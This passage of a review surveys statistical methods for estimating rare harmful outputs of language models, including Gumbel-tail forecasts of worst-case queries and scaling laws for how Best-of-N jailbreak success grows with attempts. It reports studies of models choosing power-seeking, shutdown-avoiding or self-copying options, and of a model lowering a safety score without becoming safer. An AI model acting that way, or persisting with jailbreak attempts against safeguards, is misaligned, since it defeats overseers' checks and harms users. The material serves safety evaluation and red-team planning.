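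The calibration also depends on the kind of attack. For a second kind, the original calibration gave an estimate 42% too low. Wang and colleagues reduced the error to 2.93% by recalculating precision and recall from examples of the new attack, but a developer can't do this for an attack that nobody has seen.

The experiment is a weaker test of rare-event estimation than its low probabilities make it seem. The violations are rare only because the formula multiplies a fairly high success rate by a small η. A developer could measure a 10% success rate to within a tenth of its value with about 900 independent conversations, then multiply by η, without splitting. The experiment's reference values come from the same multiplication. Splitting would be more useful for a violation that is rare even among adversarial users, but the experiment doesn't show how accurate it would be in that case.

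The method comes with a statistical guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate at every stage satisfies

$$\hat P \le \frac{P}{\delta}$$

where P is the true probability and the tester chooses δ. The bound holds even if the tester looks at the results as they come in and decides when to stop. With δ = 0.05, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being more than 20 times too high, as with importance sampling.

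This bound assumes that, at each stage, the estimated chance of passing to the next is on average no higher than the true chance. Wang and colleagues say their experiments satisfied this assumption, but they acknowledge that choosing thresholds from a finite sample can introduce errors in either direction. At one point they call the reported probability "a statistically valid upper bound", which is misleading because the inequality limits only how far the estimate can exceed the true risk. The true risk can be much higher than the estimate without breaking the guarantee, for example if the score never leads to a whole class of violations.

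### Giving promising answers more of the budget

Liu and colleagues use Weighted Ensemble, a form of splitting that never discards all the low-scoring samples. The method comes from simulations of how proteins bind to each other. It starts many answers to the same prompt and gives each an equal share of the total probability. At regular checkpoints, it groups similar partial answers and draws about the same number of copies from each group. The copies split their group's probability equally, and the original model continues each one. The estimate is the total probability assigned to the answers that fail.

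Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial answers seem likely to lead to the failure, and together they carry 1% of the probability. The method copies them until there are 500, each with a probability of 0.00002, and reduces the other 990 answers to 500. If five of the copies end in failure and none of the other answers do, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or 0.0001.

The estimate is right on average however the tester forms the groups, because copying never changes a group's total probability. The original model writes every token, so the tester doesn't have to multiply ratios along the answer, as in importance weighting, where this made the weights unstable for long agent runs. But the grouping does determine how much the estimates vary. A harm score is not very informative for the first few words of an answer, so Liu and colleagues first group answers with similar internal activity and switch to the harm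 score later.

They tested this on the same event as the altered copy, the small model TinyStories-33M writing a toxic story, which happens once in 80,000 stories. The versions that used internal activity were 1.0 to 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Poor signals made the method less efficient than ordinary sampling, at 0.38 times for using the harm score throughout and 0.18 times for random grouping.

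Even a gain of 2.2 leaves a lot of uncertainty. For the most efficient version, the average over 40 runs was within about 4% of the reference, but the standard deviation of the estimate from a single run of 14,336 samples was 1.6 times the true probability. Such a run is useful mainly for showing that the failure can happen. Only about 3% of runs gave an estimate of zero, far fewer than with ordinary sampling.

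The other task used the harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama, the average of five runs was off by 14% for disinformation, 16% for harassment and 26% for illegal goods. These errors were smaller than the altered copy's, but ordinary sampling with the same budget would typically have been more accurate for disinformation and harassment, and about as accurate for illegal goods.

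Weighted Ensemble has a practical advantage if the definition of the failure changes. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story, the altered copy's old samples became misleading. The versions of Weighted Ensemble guided by internal activity could still reuse their old samples, and their estimates stayed within 3% of the reference.

Copying the most promising answers can make sampling less efficient if the tester doesn't also preserve variety. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) describes a related method that chooses among partial answers by estimating how the finished answer will score. Yang and colleagues tried a version on ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, judging each partial answer by looking two tokens ahead. On average it was 0.87 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, because repeated copying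 left most of the samples descended from a few openings.

### Rewriting one answer many times

Dorman and colleagues reach rare outputs gradually by repeatedly rewriting finished completions. Their method cuts a completion at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version at random, with odds that favour higher scores. Repeating this produces a Markov chain, a sequence in which each completion depends only on the one before. They increased the preference for high scores over ten levels, combined the samples from all of them, and corrected for the preference to recover probabilities under the original model. The method needs only completions, so an outside tester could use it without access to the weights.

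The physicists compared Markov chain sampling with ordinary sampling on 100-token stories, giving each method about 400 million tokens. The Markov chains reached scores that ordinary sampling never produced, and gave much narrower confidence intervals for the rarest scores. But when the physicists doubled the length of the chains, some tail estimates changed by almost 100%. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

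The method also selects for whatever raises the score, whether or not that is what the score was meant to measure. Dorman and colleagues measured difficulty with a readability index that rises with the number of letters per word. Many of the stories it rated "hardest" were highly repetitive, including one that repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times in a row. Someone using this score to estimate how often the model writes advanced prose would mostly have measured how often it gets stuck repeating itself.

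Ordinary sampling couldn't confirm the probabilities in the far tail, so Yang and colleagues tested the method on five of their single-word events, whose probabilities they had measured independently. The test used 128,000 ten-token completions from GPT-2 Small per event, and the score was much the same signal that guides Iterative Unalignment. For a word with a probability of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, the estimate was accurate to within 3%. For one with a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, it was about 35% too low. The three rarer words, with probabilities from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, never appeared, so their estimates were zero.

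Iterative Unalignment succeeded on all five words with a smaller computing budget, so the score was not the problem. The Markov chains raised the frequency of the two more common words by factors of only about two and six, far too little to reach an event with probability 10⁻⁸. Yang and colleagues used the same settings for every word, and stronger or better-tuned settings might have worked better. A tester facing an unknown failure would struggle to tell that the settings were at fault, because chains that never reach the failure can still pass the standard check for convergence.

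## Forecasting the worst queries from a small test set

The sampling methods described so far have to produce the failure at least occasionally, even if that takes an altered model or several stages. Jones and colleagues try to forecast the failure without seeing it, by measuring how close the worst test queries came to causing it and extrapolating from them.

Forecasting from a small test set can work because two queries that the model refused may have very different elicitation probabilities, such as 10⁻² and 10⁻¹². The query with the higher probability is much more informative about what a larger set will contain.

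### Fitting a line to ten scores

The procedure, which Jones and colleagues call the Gumbel-tail method, has five steps:

1. Draw m test queries and measure the elicitation probability e(x) of each.
2. Convert each probability to an elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log e(x)), using natural logarithms. The score rises with the probability and has no upper limit. A probability of 0.0001 gives −2.22, 0.01 gives −1.53, and 0.99 gives 4.60.
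3. Rank the scores and estimate S(ψ), the share of all possible queries that would score above ψ. With 1,000 test queries, this is about one in 1,000 for the highest score, two in 1,000 for the next, and so on.
4. Fit the straight line log S(ψ) = aψ + b to the ten highest scores.
5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score that one query in n exceeds, and convert it back to a probability.

Step 5 sets S equal to 1/n, so that log(1/n) = aQ + b, where Q is the score we want. Solving for Q gives

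$$Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad Q_p(n)=e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

The published paper has log n − b in the first formula, which is a sign slip.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴ among 100 queries and 10⁻² among 1,000. For simplicity, we draw the line through these two points instead of fitting it to ten points, which gives a = −3.32 and b = −11.98. (With the misprinted sign, the formula would put the worst of 100 queries at 0.99 instead of 10⁻⁴.) The two scores differ by log 2, so each tenfold increase in queries halves the logarithm of the probability. The exponent goes from −4 to −2, then to −1 at 10,000 queries and −0.5 at 100,000, which gives probabilities of 0.1 and about 0.32. A developer whose riskiest query among 1,000 fails once in 100 attempts should therefore expect a set of 100,000 to contain a query that fails about one time in three.

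In general, −log Q_p(n) is proportional to n^(1/a). This is the power law that Jones and colleagues report.

### Where the line comes from

The method borrows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in large samples. Its central result is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) states in an appendix. The theorem concerns the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution, shifted and rescaled as the sample grows. If the distribution of that rescaled maximum converges to one that isn't a single point, the limit must belong to the Fréchet, Weibull or Gumbel family. Roughly, Fréchet goes with very heavy tails and Weibull with values that have an upper bound. Gumbel covers many distributions in between, including the bell curve.

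Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores lead to a Gumbel distribution. The highest of k scores then falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)), where μ sets the location and β the spread. The highest score is below x only if all k of them are, which has probability (1 − S(x))ᵏ, or about e^(−kS(x)). Setting the two expressions equal and taking logarithms twice gives

$$\log S(x)\approx-\frac{x}{\beta}+\frac{\mu}{\beta}-\log k$$

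This is a straight line in x with slope a = −1/β.

The theorem supports less extrapolation than this suggests, because μ and β are specific to one sample size k. The line is a good approximation near the highest of k scores, but the true values may curve away from it further out. This happens even with a bell curve, which satisfies the Gumbel assumption. One draw in 100 lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 more than 3.09. A line through those points puts the one-in-a-million value at 5.38, but the true value is 4.75.

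Jones and colleagues offer a separate reason to expect a straight line. When developers train language models, the average of −log p on the correct text tends to fall as a power of the amount of computing they use. Trying more queries is also a kind of optimisation, so −log of the highest probability found might fall as a power of the number of queries. They present this as intuition, and experiments are needed to test whether the line holds for a real model.

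### Three measures of risk

The same fitted line gives forecasts of three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries. The forecast is simply Q_p(n).
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ. To forecast it, find the n′ at which Q_p(n′) equals τ, and take 1/n′.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once. Jones and colleagues simulate it by drawing elicitation probabilities from the test data and, for the extreme values, from the line.

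In the worked example, the worst-query risk at 10,000 queries is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the behaviour frequency is about one in 540,000. The aggregate risk at 10,000 queries is about 43%, because the small risks from many queries with elicitation probabilities of around 1% add up. A developer who looked only for queries that usually fail would probably find none among those 10,000, even though at least one failure is almost as likely as not.

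### The misuse experiments

Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without refusing to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents, all meant to draw out harmful information. They then calculated how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them were to reply with one particular harmful sentence. They divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared the forecast from each test set with the worst query in the matching deployment set.

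The baseline assumes that all the scores follow a bell curve, or equivalently that −log e(x) is log-normal. It takes the mean and standard deviation from the whole test set, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast of the extremes. The table gives each method's typical error as a factor, converted from the average error in the base-10 logarithm.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
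|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 19 | 330 |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the typical error was a factor of 47. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of more than 2,000. Larger test sets improved the line's forecasts much more than the baseline's. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

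The line underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, and the baseline's underestimates tended to be larger. Jones and colleagues consider a method unbiased if it underestimates 50% of the time. But even the exact value of Q_p(n) would be too low 63% of the time, because n draws have a 63% chance of including at least one query from the riskiest 1/n. The line's forecasts therefore tend to be too high, which is the safer direction of error for a release decision.

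To forecast behaviour frequency, the researchers needed some queries with high elicitation probabilities, so they measured the chance of a key word once the model had written the harmful sentence up to that point. They made forecasts only when fewer than one test query in m exceeded the threshold. The baseline did badly here because the tail is steep, so a moderate error in the score becomes a huge error in how many queries exceed it. Averaging the line's forecasts over many random test sets reduced its typical error from a factor of 6 to 2.4, so much of the error in a single forecast came from which queries the test set happened to contain.

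To allow for other wordings, Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment. They sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as harmful if it contained the key word. They kept only substances for which none of 100 initial queries had an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the worst deployment query would be no worse than the worst test query. When the worst query's elicitation probability was below 0.5 in the test set and above 0.5 in the deployment set, the method predicted this 75% of the time. That figure doesn't include false alarms, so we can't tell from it how often a warning would be right.

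Sampling answers also removes much of the saving. A test of 1,000 queries with 100 answers each takes 100,000 answers, and the deployment sets in this experiment had at most 10,000 queries. A developer who wanted only the aggregate risk could have sampled one answer to each of those 10,000 queries, using a tenth as many samples. The method saves work when the deployment is much larger or when measuring each elicitation probability takes little compute. Jones and colleagues suggest ending sampling early for queries that are unlikely to score in the top ten, since only the ten highest scores matter.

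### Misaligned choices

The second set of experiments involved no attackers. Companies that build products on a language model usually give it a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets its role and tone. Jones and colleagues asked whether some system prompts might make a model choose actions its developer wouldn't want. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, covering 21 fields such as sales and medicine, and put multiple-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet under each one. Forty-one questions were about seeking power, 33 were about avoiding shutdown, and 33 were about copying the model or important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model picked the misaligned option.

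On individual questions, the worst-query forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test set had pushed the probability above 0.5, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. In those cases, the forecasts were off by 0.14 and the baseline by 0.18. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the baseline had a slightly lower absolute error (0.06 compared with 0.07) but a slightly higher logarithmic error.

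Forecasts of how many system prompts would make the model choose a misaligned answer were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work. The experiment still shows that the line can be useful for ordinary inputs as well as attacks.

### Choosing which model should do the searching

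The forecasts could also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Suppose it can buy 50,000 queries from a cheap model or 5,000 from one that writes better queries but costs ten times as much. It can sample a few hundred queries from each model, fit a line to each set, and forecast the results for 50,000 queries from the first and 5,000 from the second. It can then choose the model with the higher forecast.

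Jones and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the cheap model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the expensive one, at assumed price ratios of 10 to 100. Over 223 settings, the forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. This nine-point advantage is weak evidence that the forecasts help, because the settings are not independent trials. Many differ only in the budget, the price or the size of the test.

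In many settings, red teaming with either model would have found almost equally bad queries, so a wrong choice made little difference. When the models' worst-query risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Jones and colleagues also found that their forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. This bias favours the cheaper model, because the same budget buys more of its queries and its forecast therefore extrapolates further.

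### Errors that better arithmetic can and can't fix

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) attributes part of the error to noise that would remain even if the line were perfectly straight. The method treats the highest-scoring of 1,000 test queries as a one-in-1,000 query, but by chance it might be a one-in-300 or one-in-10,000 query. The way the method places and fits the ten points also raises the forecast on average. For a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast is what we should expect from a deployment 4.6 times larger than that. This bias grows as the method extrapolates further, which fits the overestimates that Jones and colleagues saw.

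A tester can remove this bias by adjusting the formula, but the scatter remains. For a test of 44 queries and a deployment of 891, the typical error is equivalent to misjudging the size of the deployment by a factor of 25. In the worked example, an error of that size would turn the forecast of 0.1 into 0.002 or 0.4. Schwarzer and Niekum also calculate that no rule could reduce the average squared error by much more than half if it uses only the ten highest scores and its forecast shifts and scales with them.

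Using more than ten scores reduces noise but includes less extreme queries, whose scores may follow a different trend. The line then fits the middle of the distribution better and the tail worse.

The most dangerous error occurs when the test set is missing a whole kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the queries were optimised attacks, and the rest were milder attempts. A test set of 44 queries has roughly an 87% chance of containing no optimised attacks, while a deployment set of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set has none, its ten highest scores come only from the milder attempts, and the forecast can be far too low. The medical model's odd notation poses the same problem, and no choice of formula will help if the test set lacks it.

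The problem occurs with real user prompts as well as constructed examples. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 prompts labeled as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and made each forecast from 44 prompts. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment size, and larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones. The test sets were less than half the size of the smallest ones that Jones and colleagues used, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

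Larger test sets don't reliably fix the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum tested one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on a similar set of prompts and forecast the worst result among ten times as many. The average forecast was too low when based on 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. They suspect that the overestimates arise because the scores approach a ceiling that the line doesn't account for, but their checks were inconclusive. A developer therefore can't assume that the forecasts will err on the safe side, as they mostly did in the Anthropic experiments.

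Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that the line through the test scores predicts the worst deployment scores. To do this, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set. In the password experiment, this training cut the forecast's squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. In an earlier attempt on such prompts, the trained models stopped giving usable replies, even though the results had seemed much better.

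This training needs deployment-sized sets of scored queries, so it makes most sense for a developer who must make similar forecasts many times. The training also weakens the forecast as independent evidence. Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that a model might learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. To check, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of their four-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained model leaked it in none.

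### From thousands of queries to billions

Jones and colleagues needed real queries to check their forecasts against, so they only tested extrapolations of up to about three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to carry over to billions of queries, since this takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, about twice as far as they tested.

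Small differences in the test data can change the forecast greatly when the line is extended that far. Suppose the worst elicitation probability is 10⁻¹² among 100 queries and 10⁻¹⁰ among 1,000. The line through these points gives a forecast of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ for a billion queries. If the worst of the 100 had been 10⁻¹³, the line would be steeper and the forecast would be nearly 1%. If it had been 10⁻¹¹, the forecast would be about 2 × 10⁻⁶. A hundredfold difference in one tiny probability therefore changes the forecast by a factor of almost 4,000. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

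The forecast also depends on who writes the queries. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the power law may come more from differences in harmfulness among a dataset's prompts than from variation in a model's outputs. In the misuse experiments, one model wrote all the queries about a given substance from the same instructions. A set this uniform seems more likely to have a smooth tail than public traffic, which mixes many kinds of users and requests. A red team that changes its instructions would need to fit a new line.

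A forecast for 100,000 red-team queries also does not apply to 100,000 users. Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution in every experiment, so their results don't show how accurate the forecasts are when the two distributions differ. If a red team's queries are much riskier than the public's, the forecast will be too high for ordinary traffic. A determined attacker who adapts to the model's replies could still elicit worse behavior than the forecast predicts.

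### Forecasts for reworded requests

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues estimated each query's risk with their altered copies of a model, which avoids relying on one fixed harmful sentence. They used these estimates to study what happens when people word the same request differently.

Researchers used Grok-3 to reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make the requests more effective. The rewordings often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it went from an estimated 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The researchers also checked 100 requests directly, giving Llama-3.1-8B 100 attempts at each wording. It gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in their riskiest rewording. A test that uses one wording per request can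 therefore miss most of the requests that would get a harmful answer if a user worded them differently.

Angell and colleagues then put 30% of the 7,725 rewordings into an evaluation set and treated the other 70% as deployment. They estimated the chance that the worst of n new queries would exceed a threshold τ as

$$P\bigl(\max_i e(x_i)>\tau\bigr)=1-F(\tau)^n$$

where F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of τ or less. If five of 2,300 evaluation queries exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries does so is about 89%. These predictions matched the deployment set well at a range of thresholds.

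This is an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The formula doesn't extrapolate beyond the riskiest evaluation query. If no evaluation query exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero, however large the deployment. The "unseen" queries were also similar to those in the evaluation set. Each request had 25 rewordings and the split was random, so almost every request must have had versions in both sets. The result shows that the estimated probabilities are good enough to forecast with, but not whether forecasts work for new kinds of requests.

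The obvious next step, which Angell and colleagues suggest but didn't try, is to fit the Gumbel line to these estimates instead of the fixed-sentence probabilities. A developer could then forecast the risk of harmful advice in any wording, though this would take perhaps a million sampled answers for 1,000 test queries. Errors in the estimates would add to the noise, especially because the ten highest scores would tend to include queries whose risk the sampling had overestimated.

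A developer can test the line on its own data before relying on it. With 10,000 scored queries, it can fit the line to a random 100, forecast the worst of the rest, and repeat this many times to see how large the errors are and whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low. It can also refit the line to the 20 or 50 highest scores. If the forecast changes by more than the noise would explain, the tail is probably curved. After release, the developer can keep updating the line with real queries, as Jones and colleagues recommend. But tests on the original 10,000 queries can't reveal a kind of query that is missing from them, so a low forecast is a weaker reason to approve a release than a high forecast is to delay it.

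## How attack success grows with the number of attempts

The Gumbel-tail line forecasts the worst of many different queries. An attacker more often wants one particular thing from a model and keeps trying until the model provides it. Researchers measure this kind of persistence with the attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in N attempts. If each attempt at request i succeeds with probability θᵢ, independently of the others, then for K requests

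$$\text{ASR@}N=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-\theta_i)^N\right]$$

An attempt includes the attacker's wording, the model's answer and the judge's verdict, so θᵢ depends on all three. A request counts as broken after one success, even if that success was partly luck. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) re-ran prompts that had worked and got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time.

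Their attack sends randomly altered versions of each request. They made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests and checked by hand every answer that the judge flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words, to 41% within 100 attempts, and to 78% within 10,000. For most of the models they tested, the results roughly followed a power law:

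$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N)\approx aN^{-b}$$

The curve through Claude's results at 100 and 10,000 attempts has b ≈ 0.28 and predicts a 93% attack success rate at a million attempts. Once attacks have succeeded on most requests, the left side of the formula is close to 1 − ASR@N, the share of requests on which every attempt has failed, so this share also falls as a power of N.

Hughes and colleagues then fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the success rate after up to 10,000. Across text, images and audio, the forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models that the attack eventually broke most often.

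### Why the average falls so slowly

The power law is surprising because, if each attempt at a request succeeds with probability θ, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − θ)ᴺ, which falls exponentially. When θ = 0.01, the chance that every attempt fails is 37% after 100 attempts but only 0.004% after 1,000. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed that individual requests in the 2024 data follow this exponential pattern and explained why the average follows a power law instead.

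This happens because requests differ greatly in difficulty. Like the bugs in Böhme and Falk's fuzzing data, most stay unbroken until the number of attempts approaches 1/θ and break soon after. Suppose that θ is 1/10 for half of the requests, 1/100 for a quarter, 1/1,000 for an eighth, and so on. About 33% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and 16% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of unbroken requests, even though the chance that any given request remains unbroken falls exponentially.

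Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears at large N if and only if the density of θ near zero is proportional to θ^(b−1). The shape of the curve at large N therefore depends entirely on the hardest requests. This explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the 2024 data. Success against it rose faster than any power law because the attack broke every request within its budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise in the average.

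### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

If the spread of difficulty determines the curve, a tester can estimate the spread from a small number of attempts and calculate the rest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with a method called SABER. They assume that θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. A smaller α puts more requests close to zero, and a larger β makes easy requests rarer. The density at θ is θ^(α−1) times (1 − θ)^(β−1), divided by B(α, β), the constant that makes the total probability 1. To find the unbroken share, we multiply this density by (1 − θ)ᴺ, the chance of surviving N attempts, and add up over all values of θ. The extra factor only adds N to the exponent of 1 − θ, so the total is the same constant with β + N in place of β, divided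 by the original one:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

Writing this with the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions, gives

$$1-\text{ASR@}N=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

When N is large, the approximation holds, so the share of requests still unbroken falls as N^(−α). Once most requests have broken, this is nearly the same as the 2024 power law.

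To make a forecast, the tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The version of SABER that usually worked best then starts from the measured success rate at n and uses only α:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N\approx(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Feng and colleagues tested this on the same 159 requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast ASR@1000 with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The baseline assumes each request's observed success rate is its true rate, so it treats any request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. SABER allows that many of those requests may have a small but nonzero θ.

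Nine of the twelve SABER forecasts were too low, the worst by six percentage points. Errors that are small in percentage points can also be large relative to the share of requests that resist attack. In one case, SABER forecast that 0.29% of requests would resist all 1,000 attempts, but the true figure was 0.03%. SABER needs fairly little data, though. In a related comparison, using 40 requests instead of 159 raised the average error only from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

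### Why rankings of attacks can reverse

ASR@1 is the average of θ, while ASR@N at large N depends on how many requests have a θ near zero, so an attack can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose attack X works half the time on half of the requests and never on the rest, while attack Y works 2% of the time on every request. With one attempt per request, X succeeds on 25% of requests and Y on 2%. With 100 attempts, X succeeds on 50% and Y on 87%.

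Feng and colleagues saw such a reversal with GPT-4.1-mini. The random-alteration attack from 2024 had a lower success rate with one attempt than an attack written by a specially trained model, but overtook it within 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the model-written attack.

Comparisons of defences have the same problem. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two defences on Gemma-2-9B, with 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests against each defence. With a self-check, in which the model examines the request before answering, 99.8% of attempts failed. With a separate filter, 95.6% failed. But the filter's roughly 440 failures to stop an attack were concentrated on 10 requests, while the self-check's roughly 23 were spread over 12. A developer who compared only the failure rates of attempts would have thought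 the self-check far stronger, although the attacker broke about as many requests under each defence, and a gap of two is too small to show which is better.

### What a red team leaves for users to find

Feng and colleagues simulated attacks with α = 0.4 and β = 4 to check that they could recover α and β from limited data. These values make a convenient example, though they weren't measured on a real model. With them, the unbroken share is about 1.69 × N^(−0.4).

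| Attempts per request | Requests still unbroken |
|---|---|
| 100 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 4.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.7% |

Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts at each request, and users then make a million attempts at each with the same attack. About 11% of the requests would survive the red team and 0.7% would survive a million attempts, so users would be the first to break about 10%. The effective test ratio, r, is 0.001, so the worst possible request would escape the red team and then break in use about 99% of the time. The average across requests is much lower because the red team breaks most of them first.

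The number of attempts needed rises quickly as the unbroken share shrinks. Halving that share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. For α = 0.4, that is 5.7 times as many, and cutting the share to a tenth takes 316 times as many. To reduce the share that users break first from 10% to 1%, the red team would have to make about 107,000 attempts at each request. With α = 0.2, even halving the unbroken share would take 32 times as many attempts. Feng and colleagues say that risk grows rapidly with N when α is small, but their formula implies the opposite.

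ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. If one in a million of those messages were an attempt at a given request, users would make about 2,500 attempts a day and reach a million in 400 days. Their chance of success would grow with the number of attempts as the red team's does only if their attempts were as good as the red team's and as independent of one another.

### Rival curves

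Some requests may never break, perhaps because a filter always blocks them, but the Beta law implies that every request eventually will. Feng and colleagues extend the law by setting θ = 0 for a fixed share of requests, so the success rate levels off below 100%. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits attack success with a saturating exponential, which also levels off as the attacker's computing resources increase.

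The version with unbreakable requests underestimated attack success when Zhang and colleagues fitted it to attacks on three models protected by the self-check. The attacker had broken 67%, 22% and 15% of requests after 100 attempts, but the fitted curves gave 55.3%, 18.9% and 9.3%. Even for 1,000 attempts, the curves gave 64.5%, 21.5% and 14.4%, all lower than what the attacker had achieved in 100. The researchers blame the Beta distribution, which couldn't represent a mixture of requests that broke on nearly every attempt and a long tail that rarely broke. They draw no conclusions beyond 100 attempts. Their fitting procedure was simpler than SABER's, which may also have contributed to the error. The data were also noisy, at least for the most resistant model, where a second run broke 8% of requests instead of 15%.

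Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack can change the law itself. They propose that the unbroken share falls as

$$1-\text{ASR@}N\approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}$$

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and this is an ordinary power law. If the attack gives even the safest request some minimum chance of breaking, μ is above zero and the exponential eventually dominates. With μ = 0.001, even the safest request breaks about once in 1,000 attempts. The measurements for GPT-Turbo-4.5 under attack stayed close to a power law, while the unbroken share for the much weaker Llama-3.2-3B fell far faster.

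*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the power law and this explanation of the exponential. In its model, the logarithm of θ roughly follows a bell curve across requests, so extremely hard requests are rarer than under a Beta distribution, and the exponent rises steadily as N grows. In one set of measurements, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at 100 to 1,000 attempts. Halving the unbroken share takes about 1,000 times as many attempts when the exponent is 0.1, but only 1.4 times as many when it is 2.

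Biroli fitted the log-normal curve to 400 requests, using 100 altered versions of each request and 300 answers to each version. Biroli then used the curve to forecast the results of up to 10,000 versions with one answer each. For two small Qwen models, its estimates of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta law. The log-normal curve also did better with a stricter judge, although the choice of judge greatly affected how safe the models looked. This is the best evidence for any of the curves over a hundredfold increase in the number of versions. But the fit used 30,000 answers per request, more than the 10,000 in the forecast, so it doesn't show that a small test is enough. The results also come from small open models, and mostly from an attack that needs access to a model's internals.

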